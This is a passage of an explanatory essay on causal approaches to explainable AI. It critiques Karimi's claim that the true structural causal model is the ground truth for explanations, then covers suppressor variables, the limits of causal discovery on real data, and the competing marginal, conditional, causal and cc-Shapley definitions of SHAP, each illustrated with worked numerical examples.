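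But the difference depends on what U = 1 means, which the SCM as Karimi defines it doesn't specify. If U = 1 means "ill" in one SCM and "healthy" in the other, both describe the same borrowers. To find out whether the two accounts conflict, someone would have to check which borrowers were ill. Illness would then be a visible variable, and ordinary data on illness and default would answer the question.

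The reply also saves the theorem, but limits what it shows. If one of the six questions amounts to a request for the SCM, then a different SCM is trivially a wrong answer to it, and the theorem no longer shows why someone with another question would need the SCM.

Elsewhere, Karimi adopts the opposite reading, on which the question about underlying factors does not ask for U. In a note on causal graphs that imply the same pattern of data, he grants that the two questions about data cannot distinguish SCMs with the same observational distribution. He argues that the other questions will distinguish them because at least one arrow must point in a different direction. That is true of two different graphs, but Y = U and Y = 1 − U have the same graph, so the argument does not apply to them.

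### What a single question requires

Even if its assumption holds, the necessity theorem covers the six questions together, not each one separately. Someone with a wrong SCM might still answer five of them perfectly, and most people who want an explanation have only one question.

Suppose the bank gives some borrowers financial advice. Job security affects both who gets the advice and who repays. The advice also affects repayment, and there are no other common causes.

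| Borrowers | Share of all borrowers | Repay with advice | Repay without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Insecure job | 50% | 60% | 40% |

If the bank advised everyone, 75 per cent would repay (the average of 90 and 60). If it advised no one, 60 per cent would. The calculation requires the causal graph but not the equations. Without the graph, one might compare the borrowers who got advice with those who did not, which could mislead as badly as the records in the drug example. Chen and Du cite the general rule that when the outside influences are independent of one another, the graph and the distribution of the data together determine the result of every intervention.

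The equations do matter for some counterfactuals, such as the share of insecure borrowers who would repay with advice but not without it. The table is compatible with any share from 20 to 60 per cent. If the share is 20 per cent, everyone who would repay without advice would also repay with it. If it is 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent would repay only without advice.

Sometimes even the graph is unnecessary. *FADO* defines a feature's effect as the change in the average outcome when someone sets that feature to a high value instead of a low one. It points out that SCMs that fit the same data may differ in structure and still agree on all of these effects. In that case, the effects are identifiable although the SCM is not. So Karimi is right that many questions require some causal knowledge, but they often require much less than the true SCM.

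### The process that made the data and the program that scores it

Karimi's theorems are about the process that generated the data, but two of his questions are about the predictor. To apply the theorems to those questions, he includes the predictor's inputs, hidden layers and outputs as variables in the SCM. This is legitimate, because one can attach the program that scores borrowers to a causal model of the borrowers and treat the whole as a single SCM.

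But the bank already has the part of this SCM that bears on questions about the predictor. Karimi gives three reasons why someone without the SCM could not say how inputs become outputs: a hidden variable may affect both, the outputs may influence the inputs, or there may be feedback between them. These are problems for someone who has only a record of past inputs and outputs, but not for an engineer who can enter any application and run the program, because the score depends only on the entries.

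For questions about the predictor, then, the ground truth is not elusive in the way Karimi describes. A missing causal model also can't explain why Gradient and SHAP disagree about the bank's predictor, since anyone can read the predictor's whole formula.

### Karimi's replies

Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology. He calls the true SCM a normative ideal and compares it to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule that would make the fewest errors if one knew the true probability of every outcome. Nobody has such a rule for real borrowers, but it defines the target that ordinary classifiers approximate. Karimi wants the true SCM to serve as that target for explanations, so that practical XAI methods count as approximate causal discovery.

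This is a reasonable defence of the sufficiency theorem, because a definition can be useful even when theorems follow from it quickly. But the comparison fails because engineers can count a classifier's errors without knowing the Bayes-optimal rule, whereas explanations come without labels, so naming the ideal does not yet allow anyone to measure how far away it is. Karimi writes that an explicit causal ground truth provides a "principled metric for progress", but his theorems only separate the exact SCM from all others. An SCM with one coefficient slightly off therefore fails his standard just as one with every arrow reversed does. His list of open research problems includes defining approximate causal explanations and bounding the effect of errors in causal discovery.

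The Bayes-optimal classifier depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on the probabilities. Suppose a borrower has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting. If a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, the best rule is to approve the loan, but if a default costs the bank five times what it earns from a repaid loan, the best rule is to refuse. Someone has to supply these costs, just as someone has to supply the question that an SCM is used to answer.

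Karimi also concedes that he may be replacing one hard problem with another, because recovering an SCM from data is notoriously difficult. He thinks it better to work on that problem openly than to keep producing methods that nobody can properly evaluate. For example, he interprets LIME's linear formula as an estimate of a structural equation that holds near one input. LIME varies the inputs independently, so if income and savings tend to rise together, it will test many applicants unlike any real ones, and the formula may reflect how the predictor treats them. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the explanation is about the predictor or the borrowers. Karimi has a point that the causal view makes this question explicit.

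He concedes that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns, biases or anomalies, because how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the person wants it for. For high-stakes decisions he recommends causal models, even imperfect ones. One of his reasons is that when circumstances change, typically only one causal mechanism changes, so explanations based on mechanisms should hold up better than those based on correlations. He adds that SCMs are one principled framework for causal questions, not the only one, and he acknowledges doubts about whether they fit the way people explain things.

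This position is much weaker than the necessity theorem, which requires the exact SCM, and it is also more plausible. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank refuses women more often than men needs an accurate count, which doesn't require an SCM.

### Choosing the question

An SCM determines the answer to every causal query about its variables, but a query has to be more specific than Karimi's questions. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, distinguish a why-question in ordinary language from a why-query, which specifies the event to explain, the evidence and the variables that may appear in the explanation. Ordinary questions often leave out what the event is compared with. Someone who asks why the American economy is growing at 2 per cent may have expected 5 per cent, or may be comparing it with economies that are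 shrinking, and the two cases may need quite different explanations.

The same is true of Karimi's question about why the predictor gave a particular output. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant lost 5 points through her income of 40 and gained 4 through her savings of 12. Compared with someone who earns 50, has saved 15 and just reaches the cut-off of 80, she lost 10 points through her income and 6 through her savings. Her savings therefore counted in her favour in the first comparison and against her in the second. Both explanations are correct, and knowing more about the predictor or the borrowers would not show which one she wanted.

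Lee and colleagues describe other choices that remain when the causes are known. If it rains while a sprinkler is on, removing either cause alone would leave the grass wet, so an explanation has to consider them together and divide the credit. Oxygen is a cause of a forest fire, but people usually mention the lightning because oxygen is always there. The researchers' proposed measure averages over comparisons with the rest of the population and over the orders in which one could change the variables. They prove that it meets three conditions: it gives no credit to a variable that could not have affected the outcome, it detects causes wherever a measure of this kind can (with rare exceptions), and it gives more credit to unusual causes. These conditions come from philosophy, psychology and law. They may well be good ones, but nobody could derive them from the causal model.

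Someone also has to choose the variables. Karimi's sufficiency theorem refers to the "unique true" structural causal model (SCM), but he accepts that no single way of dividing a system into variables is correct for everyone. He also writes that a perfect SCM of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use. Lee and colleagues doubt that a full set of equations would usually make a good explanation, even if researchers could learn it.

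Karimi's last question, how the decision would differ if the input were different, is also incomplete. With an income of 50, the applicant gets the loan if her savings rise accordingly but not if only the income entry on the form changes, and both results follow from the same equations.

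## What explains the data, and can the causal model behind them be found?

People often explain a predictor to learn about the world. A medical researcher might train one to recognise a disease and then look for causes of the disease among the most important inputs. A doctor might distrust a diagnosis if the explanation highlights an input unrelated to the disease. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods can't support either inference, because they systematically give importance to inputs that are unrelated to the outcome.

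### A useful input that is unrelated to the outcome

In the first example, the outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, X1, is Y plus noise. The other, X2, is only noise, which is independent of Y but correlated with the noise in X1. X1 could come from a microphone next to someone speaking in a busy street, and X2 from a microphone that picks up only the traffic.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.8 in X1 and 0.5 in X2, with a correlation of 0.8. Each unit of X2 then goes with 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.01, units of noise in X1. The best linear predictor subtracts this noise, so it outputs +1 if X1 − 1.01 × X2 is positive and −1 otherwise. The weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are 0.70 for X1 and −0.71 for X2. X2 gets slightly more weight than X1, although X2 alone predicts no better than guessing. Subtracting the noise raises the share of correct predictions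 from 87 to 97 per cent.

X2 is a suppressor variable, like age in the earlier example about loan defaults. Its weight can be more than twice that of X1, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, so looking only at the highest-ranked inputs doesn't solve the problem. The same problem occurs in neuroscience, where *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes predictors that give negative weight to an uninformative spot in a brain scan to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues believe that suppressors are widespread, and suggest lighting and weather as examples in photographs. But their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

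In the second example, X1 = Y − X2, and X2 is again independent of Y. The best predictor adds the two inputs, which gives exactly Y. If someone types in a higher X2 and leaves X1 alone, the output rises by the same amount. But if someone raises X2 in the world, X1 falls by the same amount and the output doesn't change. The first result comes from the predictor's causal model and the second from a causal model that includes the world, as with the loan applicant's income and savings.

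### Which methods give the suppressor importance

Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature attribution method should have the statistical association property before anyone uses it to learn about the data. A method has this property if it gives non-zero importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome. Each input's association is assessed on its own, so a method with the property must give X2 a score of zero.

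Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that various methods give in the first example. With the numbers above, the formulas yield:

| Method | What it measures | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how fast the output changes with the input | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP (treating the inputs as independent) | contribution relative to the average case | 0.70 × X1 | −0.71 × X2 |
| Deletion | rise in squared error without the input | 1.02 | 0.25 |
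| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling the input's values | 1.91 | 0.51 |

None of these methods has the property, and neither do LIME, Integrated Gradients or partial dependence plots (which show the average output at each value of one input). LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which trace the output of a neural network back layer by layer, generally lack it too. Whether Shapley values have it depends on the quantity they divide among the inputs. Counterfactual explanations also involve the suppressor. The smallest change that turns a prediction of +1 into −1 lowers X1 and raises X2 by almost the same amount, but making either change in the world would have no effect on Y.

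### How noise becomes evidence

The causal graph explains why X2 is useful. Y and the source of the noise in X2 both affect X1, so X1 is a collider, a variable that two arrows point to. These two causes are independent overall, but they become associated once we know the value of X1.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise, where diabetes is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes. For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is over 99 per cent if her carbohydrate intake was 20, about 21 per cent if it was 60, and less than 0.1 per cent if it was 100.

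If a large breakfast explains a high blood sugar reading, there is less reason to suspect diabetes. A good predictor will therefore treat carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, as ordinary Shapley values did in Martin and Haufe's simulation. Anyone who read those values as a finding about health would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a variant of Shapley values that uses the causal graph to avoid this error.

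### Is the suppressor's importance a mistake?

The Pattern method measures how each input varies with the predictor's output across the data, rather than how the output would respond to a change in that input. For a linear predictor, this means multiplying the weights by the covariances of the inputs. In the first example, X1 and X2 have a covariance of 0.506 and X2 has a variance of 0.5, so the score for X2 is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, which is zero apart from rounding. The tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) used this method on real recordings of brain activity. It located the signal at the back of the head after 100 milliseconds and later at the sides, as expected from how the brain processes images. The tutorial cautions against relying too heavily on the results if the predictor performs poorly.

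*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to complex predictors by applying it to a linear approximation of the predictor near one case, such as LIME's. In a small test, the outcome depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign. Two inputs each contained one signal plus or minus some shared noise, and a third contained only the noise. LIME, KernelSHAP and Gradient gave the third input substantial importance, while the new method gave it almost none.

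The new method correctly gave importance to the other two inputs, but neither is associated with the outcome on its own, so these scores violate the statistical association property. In a simpler example, two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the outcome is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe make this point with inputs of 0 and 1, but their example fails because a single 0 guarantees a product of 0.) A method with the property would have to give both inputs zero importance. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for scientific discovery, and their examples include discovering that a disease depends on an interaction between several genes. If the genes interacted like these two inputs, the property would prevent that discovery.

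Giving X2 a score of zero does not suit every purpose either. If the traffic microphone breaks and records only zeros, the predictor's accuracy falls from 97 to 87 per cent, so an engineer needs to know that the predictor relies on X2. The weight of −0.71 correctly describes the predictor and is wrong only as an answer to a question about the data. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which inputs a predictor uses, and they want researchers to define each such purpose formally.

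Their objection is stronger when someone wants to know why a predictor uses an input. A predictor that gives weight to sex when ranking job applicants may be using an association between sex and past performance ratings, or it may be subtracting the influence of sex from another input, such as a test score. An auditor can't tell which from the weight alone and has to examine the data as well.

### Different causes, same data

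An association doesn't show what causes what. Causal discovery tries to infer the causal graph from data, often by testing which variables are independent of one another. For example, if poor sleep has a direct causal link with both stress and headaches, which have no direct link with each other, there are four possible graphs.

| Causal graph | Stress and headaches in the whole population | Stress and headaches among people who sleep equally badly | What improving sleep would change |
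|---|---|---|---|
| stress → poor sleep → headaches | associated | independent | headaches |
| headaches → poor sleep → stress | associated | independent | stress |
| stress ← poor sleep → headaches | associated | independent | both |
| stress → poor sleep ← headaches | independent | associated | neither |

The graphs without a collider are Markov equivalent. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) defines this to mean that every probability distribution compatible with one of them is compatible with the others. No survey, however large, could distinguish them without further assumptions, even though they imply different effects for a sleeping pill. The collider is the only graph in its equivalence class, so data on breakfast, glucose and diabetes can reveal the direction of the arrows, given the assumptions discussed below.

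An experiment can separate equivalent graphs, but only if it changes the right variable. A trial that improved sleep would distinguish all four graphs in the table. A trial that reduced stress would relieve headaches only under the first graph, so if headaches stayed the same, the other two equivalent graphs would both remain possible.

Longer chains have larger equivalence classes. A chain of 50 variables has 50 equivalent graphs because any one of the variables could be the source of the others. Kugler and colleagues tested the FLOP algorithm on such chains and found that it recovered the links but oriented them at random. DirectLiNGAM did better because it assumes linear effects and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, and under those assumptions the data contain information about direction. On randomly generated graphs, where the classes were small, FLOP did better than DirectLiNGAM,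 even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions.

### Faithfulness and hidden common causes

Most causal discovery methods assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only if the graph implies it, and never because effects happen to cancel. An example adapted from Kugler and colleagues shows how a false assumption can lead to the wrong graph. Suppose a bank gives more advice to riskier borrowers, so that advice = risk + noise, and its losses are 2 × risk − advice + noise. If risk and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the losses that advice prevents exactly offset the higher risk of the borrowers who receive it, so advice and losses are independent. A method that assumes faithfulness would therefore leave out the effect of advice on losses. It would also reverse the other two arrows, making advice and losses the causes of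 risk.

Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. This is often fair, but in a limited sample a near-cancellation may look exact. Variables that are linked by definition, like the items in a company's accounts, can also violate faithfulness without any coincidence.

Many methods also assume causal sufficiency, the absence of hidden common causes. If losing a job makes people both miss loan payments and overdraw their accounts, but the bank doesn't record job losses, a method may infer that overdrafts cause missed payments. Some methods allow for hidden causes, but their conclusions are less definite. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) says that faithfulness and causal sufficiency cannot in general be verified from observational data.

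The search can also be hard. There are 25 possible causal graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten. Karimi writes that the sample size needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, making an exhaustive search infeasible, but this is too pessimistic for sparse graphs, in which each variable has few direct links. The subject's reputation for difficulty comes from *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (2012), which concerns the related problem of finding the simplest network that represents a probability distribution. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Claassen and colleagues (2013) proved in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* that discovering sparse causal graphs is not NP-hard, even with hidden common causes. *Causal Discovery with Fewer Conditional Independence Tests* (2024) likewise notes that the number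 of tests grows only polynomially if each variable's links have a fixed limit, but often exponentially for general graphs. These results assume that every independence test is correct. With real data some tests will give the wrong answer, and one error can lead to others elsewhere in the graph.

### When nobody has named the variables

Causal discovery starts from a list of variables, such as income and savings. A photograph file contains only pixels, not the variables that a useful causal model would contain, such as objects and light sources. Karimi calls finding these variables "concept discovery" and recommends causal representation learning, which tries to learn the variables and their causal relations together.

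The data alone don't determine the variables. Suppose a lamp has a red and a blue light, whose levels vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Every setting can be described equally well by the total amount of light (red plus blue) and the colour balance (red minus blue). These two quantities are also independent and follow bell curves, so any set of photographs of the lamp that fits one description fits the other. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that recovering hidden variables is impossible in general without additional structure. Interventions can provide that structure. Adjusting only the red light changes one variable in the first description but both in the second. Even with interventions, the usual guarantees don't fix the order or scale of the variables. And if every change in the data affects two things at once, such as the topic of a text and its sentiment, a method can't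 separate them.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether methods from three families could recover the five controls of a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. None did so consistently, and most failed even on simulated data. They gave one method 60,000 real images, including images taken after interventions on each control. It scored 0.285, where 1 means perfect recovery of the controls, and five runs produced very different causal graphs. On simulated images of the same tunnel, it scored 0.891. An ordinary predictor trained with the correct settings as labels could recover them from the real images, so those images contained the necessary information. The researchers attribute the method's poor result to noise in the real images, since it assumes that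 the same settings always produce the same image.

### How well causal discovery works on real data

Few real systems have a known causal graph. The best-known examples in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) are a network of 11 proteins with 17 arrows, for which experimental data exist, and laboratory devices such as Gamella's light tunnel. Researchers therefore mostly test their methods on synthetic data, which can be misleading. In many synthetic benchmarks, for instance, variables further down the causal order tend to have higher variance, so a method can do well just by sorting them by variance.

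*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on synthetic and real data using the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds all the arrows and adds no false ones. On synthetic data without interventions, the best method was *FoundCause* (2026), a neural network that was trained on artificial causal models and allows for hidden common causes. It scored 0.62, while a control that put the variables in random order scored 0.28. On 13 real datasets, FoundCause scored 0.21 and the best method, CDFM, scored 0.39. On the seven real datasets that included interventions, the best score was 0.46.

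These low scores don't necessarily mean the methods found the wrong causes. The reference graphs for the real datasets come from experts or experiments, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has independently verified them as the unique true graphs. Causal discovery therefore also lacks verified labels, the problem Karimi wants it to solve in XAI. Kugler and colleagues argue that it also lacks shared standards for comparing methods, and that benchmarks implicitly determine what counts as success.

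Simple statistics sometimes match or beat causal discovery methods. *CausalRivers* (2025) tested such methods on measurements from real rivers, and simple baselines occasionally matched the established ones. Jonnalagedda and colleagues tried to find out why such failures happen, using 31 quarters of data on 2,901 American companies. Three annotators judged which of 71 types of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in the accounts. The researchers then scored causal discovery methods on how well they ranked the direct effects above the others for each action, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, even though the researchers had used the annotators' judgments to choose each method's best settings. A plain correlation between an action and later changes in an item scored 0.824.

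The correlation leads partly because some items respond to many kinds of action. When the researchers ranked the actions separately for each item, the correlation scored only 0.643, but no causal discovery method exceeded 0.579. One reason for the poor results is that many actions are rare. An action had to occur about 752 times for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 132 of the 222 direct effects involved actions that occurred less often. The annotators' judgements are also uncertain, since all three agreed on only 95 of the 222 effects.

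### What partial knowledge permits

Karimi suggests replacing the full causal model with an estimate that uses existing knowledge of the subject. Even a little knowledge can help a lot. If a diary study shows that stress comes before poor sleep, and poor sleep is not a collider, then poor sleep must cause the headaches. Knowing the causal order of all the variables is often enough to estimate the effect of an intervention, even without knowing exactly which arrows exist. If there are no hidden common causes, one can compare cases that are alike in everything that comes before the variable being changed.

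When hidden causes are possible, sensitivity analysis estimates how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion. In the company data, many associations remained between actions and items that the annotators had judged to have no direct link. Jonnalagedda and colleagues calculated that a hidden common cause would have to be 11 times as strong as company size to account for these associations. This makes a single overlooked cause a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

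We can also partly explain why most of the bank's successful loan applicants are men. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied, and the bank approved half of each group. Then 80 per cent of the successful applicants are men because 80 per cent of all applicants were. But the equal approval rates don't show that loan officers treated women fairly. If the women had higher incomes and the officers held them to a stricter standard, the two effects could cancel. Comparing men and women with the same income would reveal the stricter standard, provided nothing missing from the records affects both income and approval.

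## Which inputs mattered to the predictor, and does causality settle it?

Researchers still disagree about what SHAP should compute, even for a predictor that has two inputs and ignores one of them. Karimi lists SHAP among the methods that address how a predictor turns inputs into outputs. Yet questions about the predictor should be the easiest case for the view that a causal model supplies the ground truth, because the bank already has the program and can run it on any application.

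### The Shapley value and the choice it hides

Shapley values come from a problem in game theory about how a team should share its joint earnings. Imagine that the players join the team one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in earnings when she joins. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders. For player i in a team of n,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

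where the sum runs over every coalition S of the other players, |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is what they would earn without anyone else. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S join before i.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties, and only this formula has all four. The values add up to the total earnings, a property also called completeness. A player who never changes the earnings gets nothing. Two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same value. If the earnings are the sum of two separate games, each player's value is the sum of her values in those games.

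In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the earnings are the predictor's output. But a predictor needs a value for every input, while a team can play with a member missing. For example, income + 2 × savings can't be calculated if savings is blank. Someone therefore has to decide what v(S) means when some inputs are outside the coalition S. The four properties don't help with that choice, because the Shapley formula satisfies them for any v.

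### One predictor, two sets of importances

Janzing and colleagues show how much depends on this decision with a predictor that takes two binary inputs and outputs the first, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two importances must add up to the difference, 0.5.

Most of v is beyond dispute. With neither input in the coalition, v(∅) = 0.5. With x1 in it, v = 1 whether or not x2 is there too, because f uses nothing else. The versions of SHAP differ only on v({2}), the expected output when x2 = 1 and x1 is missing:

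- The marginal version draws x1 from all the data, whatever x2 is. Half of the draws are 1, so v({2}) = 0.5.
- The conditional version draws x1 only from cases in which x2 = 1. In those cases x1 is always 1, so v({2}) = 1.
- The causal version uses the value that x1 would have if someone set X2 to 1 in the world. If X1 causes X2, this leaves X1 as it was, so v({2}) = 0.5. If X2 causes X1, it makes X1 equal to 1, so v({2}) = 1.

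Two inputs can join in two orders, so the importance of x1 is ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})], and that of x2 is ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})].

| Version | v({2}) | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 |
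| Causal, X1 causes X2 | 0.5 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Causal, X2 causes X1 | 1 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 |

If a hidden common cause keeps the inputs equal, the causal version again gives 0.5 and 0, because setting X2 would not affect X1.

### Credit for an input that the predictor ignores

Janzing and colleagues think that only the marginal version is right, and that it isn't an approximation of the conditional one. Changing the value entered for x2 doesn't change the value entered for x1, so an intervention on the entries gives exactly the marginal average. The original SHAP paper defined v conditionally and used the marginal average as an approximation because it was easier to compute, and other researchers then looked for better approximations.

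The conditional Shapley value gives 0.25 to x2, an input that f ignores. This is consistent with the rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, because the rule concerns contributions to v, not f. Under the conditional definition, x2 raises v from 0.5 to 1 when it joins first, because knowing x2 reveals the value of x1.

Their experiments add less than their argument. They used linear predictors, some with simulated inputs and some with smartphone sensor data, and defined an input's correct importance as its weight times its difference from its average. The marginal Shapley value came closer to this than the conditional one. But for a linear predictor the marginal Shapley value equals that quantity by algebra, so the result followed from their definition.

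The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the predictor on impossible inputs. To compute v({2}) here, it uses the pair (0, 1), which never occurs. A complex predictor may behave strangely on such inputs because training never corrected its outputs there, and the fairwashing described earlier exploited this. A second predictor, g(x1, x2) = x2, has the same output as f in every real case, but the marginal version gives (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g. The conditional version gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. An engineer who has to maintain the program needs to know whether it is f or g, but a scientist who studies the data learns nothing from the difference.

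Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make the same distinction. They recommend the marginal version (which they call interventional) for explanations that should be true to the predictor, and the conditional version for those that should be true to the data. They tested the first recommendation on a predictor of loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, then set them to their averages one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. As in the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, the result was certain in advance. The predictor was linear in the log odds, so an input's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting it to its average.

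Their second, more informative test used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They simulated the response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear predictor that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it also assigned importance to genes that the Lasso had left out. But the marginal ranking improved when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Changing the predictor worked about as well as changing the ranking, and the Elastic Net took seconds while the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the predictor than the explanation.

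Conditional values can also assign importance to a feature that isn't an input. Chen and colleagues trained a predictor of mortality without body mass index, and the conditional version still gave it some importance because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. They suggest that this could expose a predictor that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its designers left out. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the marginal version evaluates the predictor outside the context in which people use it, and so reveals little about its impact on real populations. This gives an auditor good reason to want more than marginal values, but it doesn't show that those values describe the program incorrectly.

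The marginal version is the most common, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which develops the conditional version, calls the choice "not a settled matter".

### Causes outside the computer

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the causal version so that explanations of a prediction would respect causes in the world. They trained a predictor of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October 2012 with a day in December 2012, both about 13 degrees. It predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions almost identically, by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and the season affects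 the temperature. The causal version credits both season and temperature, and explains the two days differently.

Another proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, uses the conditional v but counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends these values for data with very many features. In the bicycle example, asymmetric Shapley values give most of the credit to the season. In the two-input example, if X2 causes X1, then x2 must join first. It raises v from 0.5 to 1 and x1 adds nothing, so x2 gets an importance of 0.5 and x1, the only input that f uses, gets 0.

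The causal version gives 0.25 and 0.25 for the same predictor, data and causal graph. Replacing the asymmetric version's conditional v with the causal one changes nothing here, because v({2}) is 1 either way, so the two versions differ only in which orders they count. Heskes and colleagues say the better choice may depend on the context. Some psychological theories hold that people judge causes by imagining several orders of events, which favours averaging. Others hold that people mainly credit the root cause of a chain, which favours the asymmetric version.

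They give one technical reason for caution about asymmetric values. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 when two independent fair coins differ. When the output is 1, each coin has an importance of 0.25. If someone declares that the first coin precedes the second but has zero effect on it, the asymmetric importances become 0 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second, although neither the data nor the predictor has changed.

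Computing either version also requires knowledge of causes in the world, at least a partial causal order. The causal version further requires knowing whether the remaining associations come from hidden common causes. The marginal version requires no causal knowledge, which was the original advantage of asking about the predictor.

### cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe move further from the predictor. Their cc-Shapley values (the letters stand for "causal context") concern the real outcome Y. They keep the Shapley weights but replace the change in v with

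E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

which is how much observing X_j changes the expected outcome after someone has set the features in S from outside. The purpose is to stop colliders from making suppressor variables look important.

In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, a patient has a glucose reading of 130 and a carbohydrate intake of 100. The best predictor estimates her chance of diabetes at about 0.04 per cent, against an average of 15 per cent. With the reading alone, the estimate would be 17.7 per cent. Conditional Shapley values divide the fall of 15 percentage points into −8.8 for the carbohydrates and −6.1 for the glucose. The cc-Shapley value of the carbohydrates is zero, because a glucose reading set by hand is not evidence about diabetes, and neither is carbohydrate intake alone. The value for glucose is still −6.1. The other 8.8 points are assigned to neither input, so completeness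 fails, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of treating the feature under study differently from its context.

They criticise the causal version of Heskes and colleagues for giving carbohydrates a negative importance in this example. That criticism is right if the importance is meant to describe diabetes. As a description of the predictor, though, the negative number is correct and the zero is wrong, because the predictor treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. Causal methods that explain the outcome can also disagree with cc-Shapley. Do-Shapley values, which measure how setting features in the world would change Y, are zero for both inputs because neither the breakfast nor the reading causes diabetes.

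Martin and Haufe tested their method on 3,000 random linear structural causal models with eight features each. They measured how strongly one feature predicted the outcome, first alone and then alongside a second feature that they either observed or set. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the result a great deal, while setting it changed nothing. They recovered the causal graphs from the data with DirectLiNGAM, but they had generated the data with the kind of noise this algorithm needs.

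In a second, simulated example, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values gave body mass index a negative importance because two blood sugar measurements acted as colliders, and cc-Shapley values restored the positive sign. This example is the best evidence for the method because the researchers knew the true effect. On real measurements of eight proteins, the cc-Shapley values for two of them were closer to the simple associations than the ordinary Shapley values. This is weak support, since simple associations can miss interactions.

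The method also requires the causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes. Its basic form requires training two new predictors for every pairing of a feature with a coalition, and with 20 features, each feature has 524,288 coalitions.

### Different questions, different zeros

Set side by side, the versions look less like rivals.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Marginal | How does the output change when someone types in these values and draws the other entries from the data? |
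| Conditional | How does the expected output change when someone learns these values? |
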